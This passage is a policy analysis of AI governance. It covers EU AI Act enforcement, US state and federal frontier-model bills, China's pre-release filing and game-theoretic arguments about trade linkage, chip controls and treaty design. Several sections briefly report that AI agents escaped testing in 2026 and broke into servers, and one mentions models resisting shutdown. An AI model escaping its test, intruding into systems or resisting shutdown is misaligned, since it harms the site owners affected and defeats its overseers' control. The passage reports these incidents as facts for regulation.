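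The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model taken off the market. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

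A voluntary code of practice gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

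Refusing to sign the code has had few visible consequences for Meta, and the disadvantages are modest. The company has the same legal duties as the signatories but must show by some other means that it meets them. The Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may get more requests for information, and it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But a refusal matters less here than it did with the pledges companies made to the White House or in Seoul, because the Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code.

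### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests are binding, and the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer. Mätzler, who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the office now expects providers to have their documents ready.

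The summer's break-ins were a harder case for the office. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission before going public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The office asked the two companies for details in October, then asked on 6 November how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

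The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI had told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission has made American companies answer its questions, but it has not fined any developer under these rules or yet shown that it can make these companies change anything.

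The companies also have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover models in testing. A Commission official answered that the office would not apply the rules inside a test, but would if a model escaped the test and affected the EU market, as the office believes happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* expects this broad reading to lead to the first court battles.

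The official's argument looks weak, because a developer puts a model on the market by supplying it to someone, and an agent's break-in to a server hardly counts as supply. Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger argument. It requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that stem from developing them as well as from selling them. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such models in Europe, but they could argue that the duty covers only the models they have released, not experimental ones. If a court agreed, the Act would not cover the period before release, when developers first use their strongest systems and when the 2026 break-ins happened.

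### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All developers covered by the act must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the office of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury.

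National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, that is 0.002% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, although whistleblowers can sue an employer that punishes them for speaking up. The fine alone would give a large developer little financial reason to obey, so the law relies on embarrassment and on the evidence that published documents would provide in other lawsuits.

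An earlier and much stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry then weakened SB 53 as well.

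Something similar happened in New York after the legislature had voted. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final text, which she signed in March 2026, follows California's disclosure model. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

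The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lets an office in New York's financial regulator write detailed rules, so the state could tighten some duties later without passing another law.

Illinois has gone furthest. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with audits starting in January 2028. The auditor must have no financial conflict of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements, while Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing. A company that already allows outside review has less to lose from a law that requires its rivals to allow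 it too.

### Washington's fight over who makes the rules

Many technology companies would rather follow one federal law than several state laws. Congress can make this possible through pre-emption, or overriding state laws on a subject. The companies say that differing state rules slow development, while their critics suspect that they want a weak federal law to replace stronger state ones. The Senate rejected a broad pre-emption proposal by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, and supporters then failed to attach another to a defence bill.

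Trump tried to bypass Congress with an executive order in December 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from them. But a president cannot cancel a state law, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) notes. Pressure may still work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any judge decided the case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That law concerned decisions about jobs, credit and housing. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois still stand.

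The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of frontier models to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and undergo outside review. The heaviest duty would fall on companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the partisan newsletter amuse on X. These companies would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety framework is good enough, as well as whether they follow it. None of the state laws gives outsiders this say in the standard.

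The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who wants his own state to regulate developers, objected to a three-year block because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In November Trahan proposed overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, it would override California's 15-day deadline, but Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline.

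The AI Incident Reporting Act, a narrower bill sponsored by Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make developers of designated models tell the Commerce Department within seven days if a model resists shutdown or shows certain dangerous abilities, or if someone steals its weights. Commerce would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

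The November elections made a federal law more likely and broad pre-emption less likely. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Both bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by the end of November. She would probably still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster and Trump can veto whatever passes. If every member voted and all Democrats were in favour, overriding a veto would still take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

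Incident reporting looks like the easiest part to pass because it has a Republican sponsor, it doesn't restrict any products, and the government needs the information for its new channel with China.

### China's check before release

China already has something close to the licensing that Washington considered and dropped. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The filing works much like a licence because officials can send an application back or leave it unanswered. A total of 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024.

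The technical standard that China introduced for these assessments in 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that offends "core socialist values". A company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, so it cannot pass by refusing everything. The standard was designed mainly to control what a chatbot tells its users, and it covers much less of what an agent might do to a computer network.

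Regulators have begun to fill that gap. Lee and Hedlin report that the Cyberspace Administration recently required safety tests, ways to trace models and protection against loss of control, and that officials visited Chinese developers to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But several ministries share the work, and some lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at research institutes that have no power to demand a company's records. The filing rules also exempt models not offered to the Chinese public, which leaves a gap around internal use, much as the European research exemption may.

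The table shows where these laws stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Status | What developers must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Document models; for the most advanced, also test them, reduce risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | $1 million per violation |
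| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California, under a state office that can write rules | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Ban on false statements from January 2027; most duties from January 2028 | Much the same as in California, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's generative AI rules | In force since August 2023 | Pass an assessment and file before public launch | Suspension of the service, with fines under other laws |

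### How companies and their governments push back

A developer can avoid a market's rules by keeping its product out. In 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handled images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Matt Schruers, head of an American industry association, warned in December 2026 that some services might leave states where compliance became too hard. So far, large developers have withheld particular products rather than abandoned whole markets. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users for about a month, made changes and came back.

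Withholding a model also doesn't protect the country that loses access to it. The agents that escaped in 2026 attacked European sites, and would have done so whether or not anyone in Europe could buy the model.

A country's laws have the least power over a company with no business there to lose. In January 2025 DeepSeek told the same Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the Italian app stores. But Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models and run them on their own machines.

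Regulators also depend on the companies for much of what they know. According to an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Act's strictest duties depend on what providers declare about their own models. The Act's enforcers can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, but the letter's signatories urge the EU to build the capacity to check providers' compute figures and test results itself. Lee and Hedlin report that the American testing centre has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have given the American centre $300 million over three years.

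Even with more money, regulators would hire from a small pool of experts. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works for the Californian office that receives incident reports, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI. Such moves make it harder to find an expert on these laws who has no connection with the companies, though they need not corrupt anyone and they bring useful knowledge into government.

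The US government may be the largest obstacle to Europe enforcing the AI Act against American developers. After the European Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The EU exported more than €500 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so each extra percentage point of tariff would amount to about €5 billion a year. That is more than the maximum AI Act fine for any developer with annual sales below about €170 billion. The Commission has kept asking questions, but a president who saw a formal case as an attack on American industry could respond to a minor fine with tariffs that cost the EU far more.

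### Can a law require good faith?

A court or regulator can make a developer's staff attend a hearing, hand over records and let an auditor in, but it cannot make them open to changing their minds or make them mention a worry that nobody asked about. American labour law comes closest to trying. It requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith, though neither side has to agree to anything or make a concession. Officials look for outward signs of bad faith, such as refusing to meet. In 1956 the Supreme Court held that an employer who claims it cannot afford a pay rise may have to back the claim with figures. A similar rule could require a developer that calls a safety test unworkable to show the regulator the results that led it to that view.

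A developer's good faith matters little when the question is factual. An inspector can count incidents, and an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it listed, even if the company resents the visit. Good faith matters far more when the law lets the developer set the standard. Under SB 53, each large developer defines its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, so an evasive company could comply by writing an easy framework and following it. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would make that harder by judging the framework itself.

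Legal demands are also less useful when the regulator doesn't know what to ask. A demand for records produces only what somebody wrote down, and Virkkunen complained that developers had sometimes failed to notice what their agents did. In such cases, the law can do more by protecting employees who report problems than by making demands of their employers. SB 53 lets a worker sue over retaliation, and the EU's whistleblower tool takes anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who made the report.

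## Can rewards and penalties bring a leading state in?

The leader in the ten-state example has no reason of its own to join, so the other states would have to change what it gets by staying out. They can try issue linkage, which means tying cooperation on one issue to benefits or penalties in another. A government that would otherwise free ride on other countries' AI safety rules may join if staying out means losing export markets or chips. Trade suits this because a state can withhold it from one country at a time.

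### How large a penalty?

Suppose all ten states have joined. As before, each state's restraint gives every state 1, while an ordinary state loses 3.5 by restraining itself and the leader loses 6. An ordinary state gets 6.5 if it stays and 9 if it leaves while the other nine continue their restraint, so it stays only if leaving brings a further loss of more than 2.5. The leader gets 4 if it stays and 9 if it leaves, so it stays only if that further loss is more than 5.

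Stricter agreements need larger penalties for leaving. A state that leaves avoids the burden of its own restraint but loses the benefit of 1 that it got from that restraint. If stricter rules raise the leader's burden from 6 to 9 without adding any benefit, the penalty has to exceed 8 instead of 5.

Rewards alone can't keep all ten states in. Each would need a payoff of at least 9 to stay willingly, or 90 in total, and full cooperation produces only 62.5. But a reward can make up for a penalty that is too small to keep the leader in. Suppose a penalty reduces any state's payoff from leaving by 3, from 9 to 6. The nine ordinary states would stay, since each gets 6.5 inside, but the leader gets only 4 inside and would leave. If each of the nine gives the leader 0.25, all ten states get 6.25 and do better by staying.

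Dutta and Mateen (2025), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, are more hopeful about payments. In their climate model, a club has at most three members without payments, but it includes half of all countries when members pay non-members. If non-members can pay too, every country may join. In AI, however, the state that needs the most persuading is the United States, which is also the richest, and few governments could justify such payments to their voters.

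### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A penalty deters the leader only if the leader expects the others to impose it, and trade penalties usually hurt both sides. When the leader leaves, each of the other nine loses the benefit of the leader's restraint, which was worth 1. Suppose each would lose another 0.4 by cutting trade with the leader. Punishing the leader is then worthwhile only if it has a better than 40% chance of bringing the leader back. If the leader retaliates and raises that loss to 1.2, punishing it isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to return. The nine might still punish it to discourage one another from leaving, but the leader would have reason to doubt that they would.

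The European Union (EU) once threatened the United States with tariffs, and Washington believed the threat. Barrett (2008) describes the case in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. WTO rules allowed the EU to respond with its own tariffs. The EU chose politically sensitive goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state, and planned to start in December 2003, less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the deadline.

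It would be harder to repeat this over AI. The United States had broken a trade rule it had already accepted, and steel tariffs were much easier to give up than a lead in AI would be. The WTO's appeals body has also been unable to function since December 2019, when it lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments. Barrett himself warns that trade restrictions powerful enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy.

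### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set falling limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-depleting chemicals then common in refrigerators and air conditioners. It also banned trade in them between members and non-members. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer countries to trade CFCs with. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite a statistical study by the economist Ulrich Wagner, who found that because of this trade ban, early adoption by some countries led others to join.

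The protocol also had a minimum participation clause. It took effect only once at least eleven states, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the first to sign did not risk acting alone. Such a clause is much weaker without a trade penalty, because the only threat to a state that stays out is that the others won't act either. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, has noted that this threat is rarely credible. In the ten-state example, the nine ordinary members would get 5.5 each by going ahead without the leader and nothing by giving up, so the leader could safely ignore a clause that required all ten.

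Members of the ozone treaty also gave up unusually little by enforcing its trade ban, since they were phasing out CFCs anyway. The ban put pressure mainly on poorer countries, because the industrial powers already had reason to want the chemicals gone.

*Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (Shepherd, 2014) argued that similar clauses could help bring the United States into a climate agreement, drawing on the ozone treaty and conventions on endangered species and hazardous waste. The waste treaty, the Basel Convention, is an awkward precedent because the United States signed it in 1990 but has never ratified it, and American companies still trade waste with member countries under separate agreements that the convention allows. A trade clause puts little pressure on a large economy if the treaty lets members keep trading with that economy.

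### Nordhaus's climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed that club members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated whether 15 countries and regions would join under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. None joined without a tariff.

In one example, the United States is deciding whether to join a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton, which all the other rich countries have joined. It is $8.2 billion a year better off outside if the club has no tariff on nonmembers, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside if the tariff is 4%. Of this $52.3 billion change, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the tariffs it would face as an outsider, and $36.7 billion comes from being able, as a member, to impose tariffs on the countries still outside. The club therefore offers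 a reward for joining as much as a penalty for staying out, and the reward comes at the expense of other countries.

| Carbon price per ton | What it took to get countries to join |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | A tariff of 2% or more brought in every region, or nearly every one |
| $50 | A tariff of 5% or more achieved over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | Even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region |

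The club failed at $100 because cutting emissions becomes much more expensive as the carbon price rises, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. At that price, most countries preferred to pay the tariff. With fewer members, fewer countries imposed it, which made staying out even easier. An AI agreement requiring developers to delay their best models could fail in the same way, even if the same penalties were enough to make them report accidents.

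Nordhaus assumes that an amended trade law would stop non-members from retaliating. This assumption matters a great deal because a small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it if nobody responds. He also warns of the danger to the world trading system and presents the club as an extended example, not a specific treaty proposal. In a later version by Iverson (2024), the United States and the EU lead the club and impose tariffs on countries that don't price carbon at a set fraction of the leaders' own level. This achieves about a third of the ideal global emissions cuts. US participation is much easier to explain in this version because the United States is making the threat.

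### Linking trade to cooperation in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg show that if outsiders can retaliate, linkage can work only if free trade with everyone is worth more to a country than free riding. Even then, either every country joins or none does, and both outcomes are stable. A country gains by joining only if it expects more than half of the others to join.

They tested this with students at two German universities, who played in groups of five for money. In each round, a player handed in either a red card, which benefited the whole group, or a black card, which earned that player 3 more in the unlinked game. In the linked game, players who handed in different cards also lost their gains from trading with each other. The instructions mentioned only cards and payoffs, not trade. Each group played five rounds of the unlinked game, then voted four times on whether to link, playing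 five more rounds after each vote.

The main comparison, across 80 groups, varied the value of trade with each partner (3 or 1) and the rules for adopting the linked game. In the "unilateral" groups, a single vote imposed the linked game on everyone, and all five players could still choose either card. The "multilateral" groups needed three votes when trade was worth 3, or four when it was worth 1, and anyone who voted for the link had to hand in red cards if it passed.

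| Value of trade | How groups decided | Groups that linked after the first vote | Groups that linked after the last vote | Red cards in linked groups at the end | Average payoff in linked groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Unilateral | 80% | 80% | 94% | 21.7 of a possible 22 |
| High | Multilateral | 50% | 95% | 99% | 21.6 of a possible 22 |
| Low | Unilateral | 100% | 75% | 72% | 12.4 of a possible 14 |
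| Low | Multilateral | 40% | 75% | 100% | 14 of a possible 14 |

Linkage helped most when trade was valuable or when players had to commit first. It did worst when trade was worth little and one player could impose the link. All 20 groups in that situation tried linking, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. Their average payoff fell from 11.3 before linking to 10.8 just afterwards.

A failed link can leave players worse off than if nobody had cooperated. If two of the five hand in red cards when trade is worth little, the group averages 11 in the unlinked game but 8.6 in the linked one, compared with 9 if nobody cooperates. Groups also found it hard to recover. In 15 of the 18 cases in which a unilateral group failed to coordinate, it either kept failing or went back to the unlinked game.

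A coalition that wants to use trade to enforce AI rules should therefore sign up enough members before imposing penalties. The experiment provides less evidence about how to influence a leading state, because all five players were identical and none had a market large enough to make the others back down.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies linkage to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would need laws that meet minimum international standards and a regulator able to enforce them. In one version, a country would have to license large training projects, the companies that run them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified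 countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar airlines from states that fall short. Trager and colleagues would have each government supervise its own AI companies, so a leading state would not have to show its developers' secrets to foreign inspectors. But other countries would have to trust American regulators to be strict with American companies.

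Under the proposal, the organisation could make its penalties more credible by requiring members to write the trade restrictions into their own laws. A country unwilling to penalise outsiders would lose its own certificate. Governments would then not need to find the political will for each new penalty. But Trager and colleagues admit that if one of a few key markets left, others might follow until the stronger agreement weakened or collapsed.

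Large markets and chip exporters have the most power to reward or penalize other countries, and the United States is both. If it joined, few countries could do without certification. If it stayed out, the members would have to ban products made with American AI, including many that their own companies use. Such a ban would be harder to enforce than one on uncertified aircraft, because a customs officer can't tell which AI model helped to design a car. China exports more manufactured goods than any other country, so a ban on goods made with uncertified AI could hurt it badly. But the members would again struggle to prove which goods were covered, and they would lose a major supplier.

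### Chips as a lever

Belfield would rely on chip exports alone. His Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let a country import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had found its AI rules adequate. Member states would first give each chip an identity number and record its owner. Later they could inspect data centres and require chips to report their location or to stop working without regular approval.

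Very few suppliers would have to cooperate. Belfield writes that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has six to 59 manufacturers. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A country also can't protect itself for long by stockpiling, because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

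These states have already used much of their threat against China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so what it has left is mostly the offer to relax the controls if China accepts safety rules. Belfield sees this as an advantage over controls that China could do nothing to lift. China would have to believe the offer, though, and the United States tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The United States would also have to care more about China's restraint than about keeping China behind.

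The other suppliers could in theory withhold supplies from the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips that Nvidia designs, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. But TSMC would lose its best customers, Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts. Even under an embargo, the United States would still have the world's largest stock of working AI chips. Withholding chips would work much better on countries that want big data centres but don't make the chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

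China has shown that threatening to restrict supplies can win concessions from the United States. In October 2025 it announced strict export licensing for rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended those rules for a year and the United States suspended a rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China was bargaining over trade and technology, not safety. To get a binding AI agreement this way, it would have to want limits on American developers enough to use its leverage on them instead, and it would presumably have to accept similar limits itself.

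### Sharing the benefits of AI

Leading states can also offer rewards. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things these states could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips and training; access to finished systems; and the money that AI earns. Access could depend on following international safety standards. The precedent is Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered help with civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

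A leading state has selfish reasons to make such an offer. It can win customers for its companies and diplomatic support against its rival, and it becomes safer if more countries follow the standards. So far the sums have been small. Dennis and colleagues report that the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help developing countries buy American AI.

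Sharing could also make a race between leading states less tempting. In the earlier example of two equal countries, winning was worth 60 more than losing, and the temptation to accelerate was 12. If the winner had to give the loser 15, the gap would shrink to 30 and the temptation would fall to 6. Mutual caution would then need only half as much shared danger to be stable.

But the winner of the race would have little reason to keep a promise to share. Dennis and colleagues note that a state might break its promise after others had come to rely on it. Sharing money leaves the race much as it was, but sharing technology can help the country behind to catch up and so encourage it to compete harder.

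The United States could in principle make an offer of this kind to China, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that it might do so to reassure its rivals if it were far ahead. No other country has frontier AI to offer the United States, and most recipients would be countries without frontier developers. A provider can easily use a reward to control these countries by threatening to withdraw it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect benefit sharing to reinforce the power of the United States and China unless other countries find ways to bargain for better terms.

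### Could middle powers act together?

Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could take the lead. In 2025 it was the largest market open to the big technology companies and OpenAI's second largest, so it could ask for access to frontier models and help in building its own. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers in general, countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, to act together. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

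Together these countries have considerable assets, but each is difficult to use against a leading state.

| Asset | Some of the main holders | What makes it difficult to use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, Japan | A ban affects future chips, not those already running |
| Chip production and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Both rely on the United States for their security |
| Customers | EU, India | Their own companies would lose American services |
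| Researchers | India, Britain, Canada, France | Governments can't easily stop people from moving abroad |
| Energy and land for data centres | Gulf states, Canada, Norway | They want the investment, and developers can build elsewhere |

The holders also want different things. The British think tank Chatham House finds that worry about losing access to frontier technology has made middle powers less keen on strict rules. It also reports that critics accuse Europe of regulating an industry in which it has little at stake. Several countries in the table, including Japan, South Korea and India, have joined Pax Silica, so they would be threatening a government they have just asked for secure supplies.

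Both leading states have shown how they might respond. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of the company's chips, carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

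A coalition could protect its members better by agreeing, before the leader makes its first threat, to share the losses from retaliation. If nine states share the task of imposing a penalty of 5 on the leader, each has to inflict only about 0.56, compared with 1.25 if there are four. But the leader can direct all its retaliation at whichever member is most likely to give in, and the coalition would need to compensate that member quickly.

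Middle powers have a better chance of bringing a leading state in if they ask for less. In the ten-state example, if the leader loses 1.5 by following a rule, the penalty needs to be just over 0.5, a tenth of what the original agreement required. The United States might agree to report serious AI accidents promptly to avoid a dispute with several large markets, but it would not accept limits on training its best models for that reason.

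## What do the powerful want in return for joining, and what does it cost?

A governance body can also attract powerful states by giving them rights that other members don't have. The founders of several international bodies did this after 1945, mainly to assure strong states that nobody would outvote them or learn their secrets. These concessions often persuaded these states to join, but limited what the bodies could do to them afterwards.

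### The veto and the Baruch Plan

Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto any of its decisions except procedural ones. The governments that met in San Francisco in 1945 to found the UN remembered the League of Nations, which the United States never joined and which Germany, Italy and Japan left. Smaller states still objected to the veto. Tom Connally, an American senator, told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would have torn up the UN Charter too. He ripped up a copy of the draft, and the smaller states gave in.

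The veto means a powerful state takes little risk by joining the UN Security Council, because the Council can never order that state to do something it would refuse. None of the five permanent members has ever left. The drawback was plain in February 2022, when Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. The veto is also almost impossible to remove, since all five must consent to any change to the UN Charter. India, now the world's most populous country, still has no permanent seat. Permanent rights would go out of date much faster in AI, where developers overtake each other within months.

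In June 1946 the United States tried the opposite approach with nuclear energy. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect every country and punish violations. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied that states should destroy the weapons first, and insisted on keeping its veto. Ten of the commission's twelve members backed the plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

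The veto was probably not the only obstacle. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own bomb programme and admitted inspectors from a body with a Western majority, while the United States kept its bombs for an unstated period and its knowledge of how to build them permanently. Stalin may have been unwilling to accept any version. But Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier American draft, warned that the provisions on punishment would almost certainly prevent Soviet agreement. A state that is behind has little reason to accept a freeze, as several of the AI race models also predict, and even less if it can't block the penalties.

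### Reserved seats and an unequal treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, gives strong states a place on its 35-member board but no veto. Its statute reserves ten seats for the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It also reserves a seat for the most advanced member of each region not represented among the ten. The agency's general conference, in which every member has one vote, elects the other 22. Because the statute doesn't name the privileged states, the list can change. The members raised the number from nine to ten in the 1980s to make room for China.

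An AI body that copied this rule would have to decide what "most advanced" means. If it counted chips, a Gulf state that hosts large data centres could win a seat without having trained a frontier model. If it counted models, France might get in with a small fraction of the compute. Every government would argue for the measure that favoured it most, but that would do less damage than a dispute over who holds a veto.

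The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, offered the powerful much more. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons. Every other member had to agree not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they got a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. About 190 states joined on these terms.

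France and China stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, although it recognised their arsenals from the start, so even a large privilege doesn't guarantee that a powerful state will join. India has always called the treaty discriminatory and never signed it. Many members without nuclear weapons complain that inspectors check their compliance, while nobody can enforce the nuclear states' vague promise to disarm. A treaty that let the United States and China continue frontier training while other countries gave it up would invite the same complaint. Its drafters could reduce the problem by attaching deadlines and numerical targets to the privileged states' promises.

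The United States made one gesture towards equality. West German and Japanese companies feared that inspections would put them at a commercial disadvantage, so President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian nuclear plants to inspectors too, except for sites important to national security. The United States gave up little by making this offer, and it answered an objection that rival AI developers would certainly raise.

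### Inspectors at the factory gate

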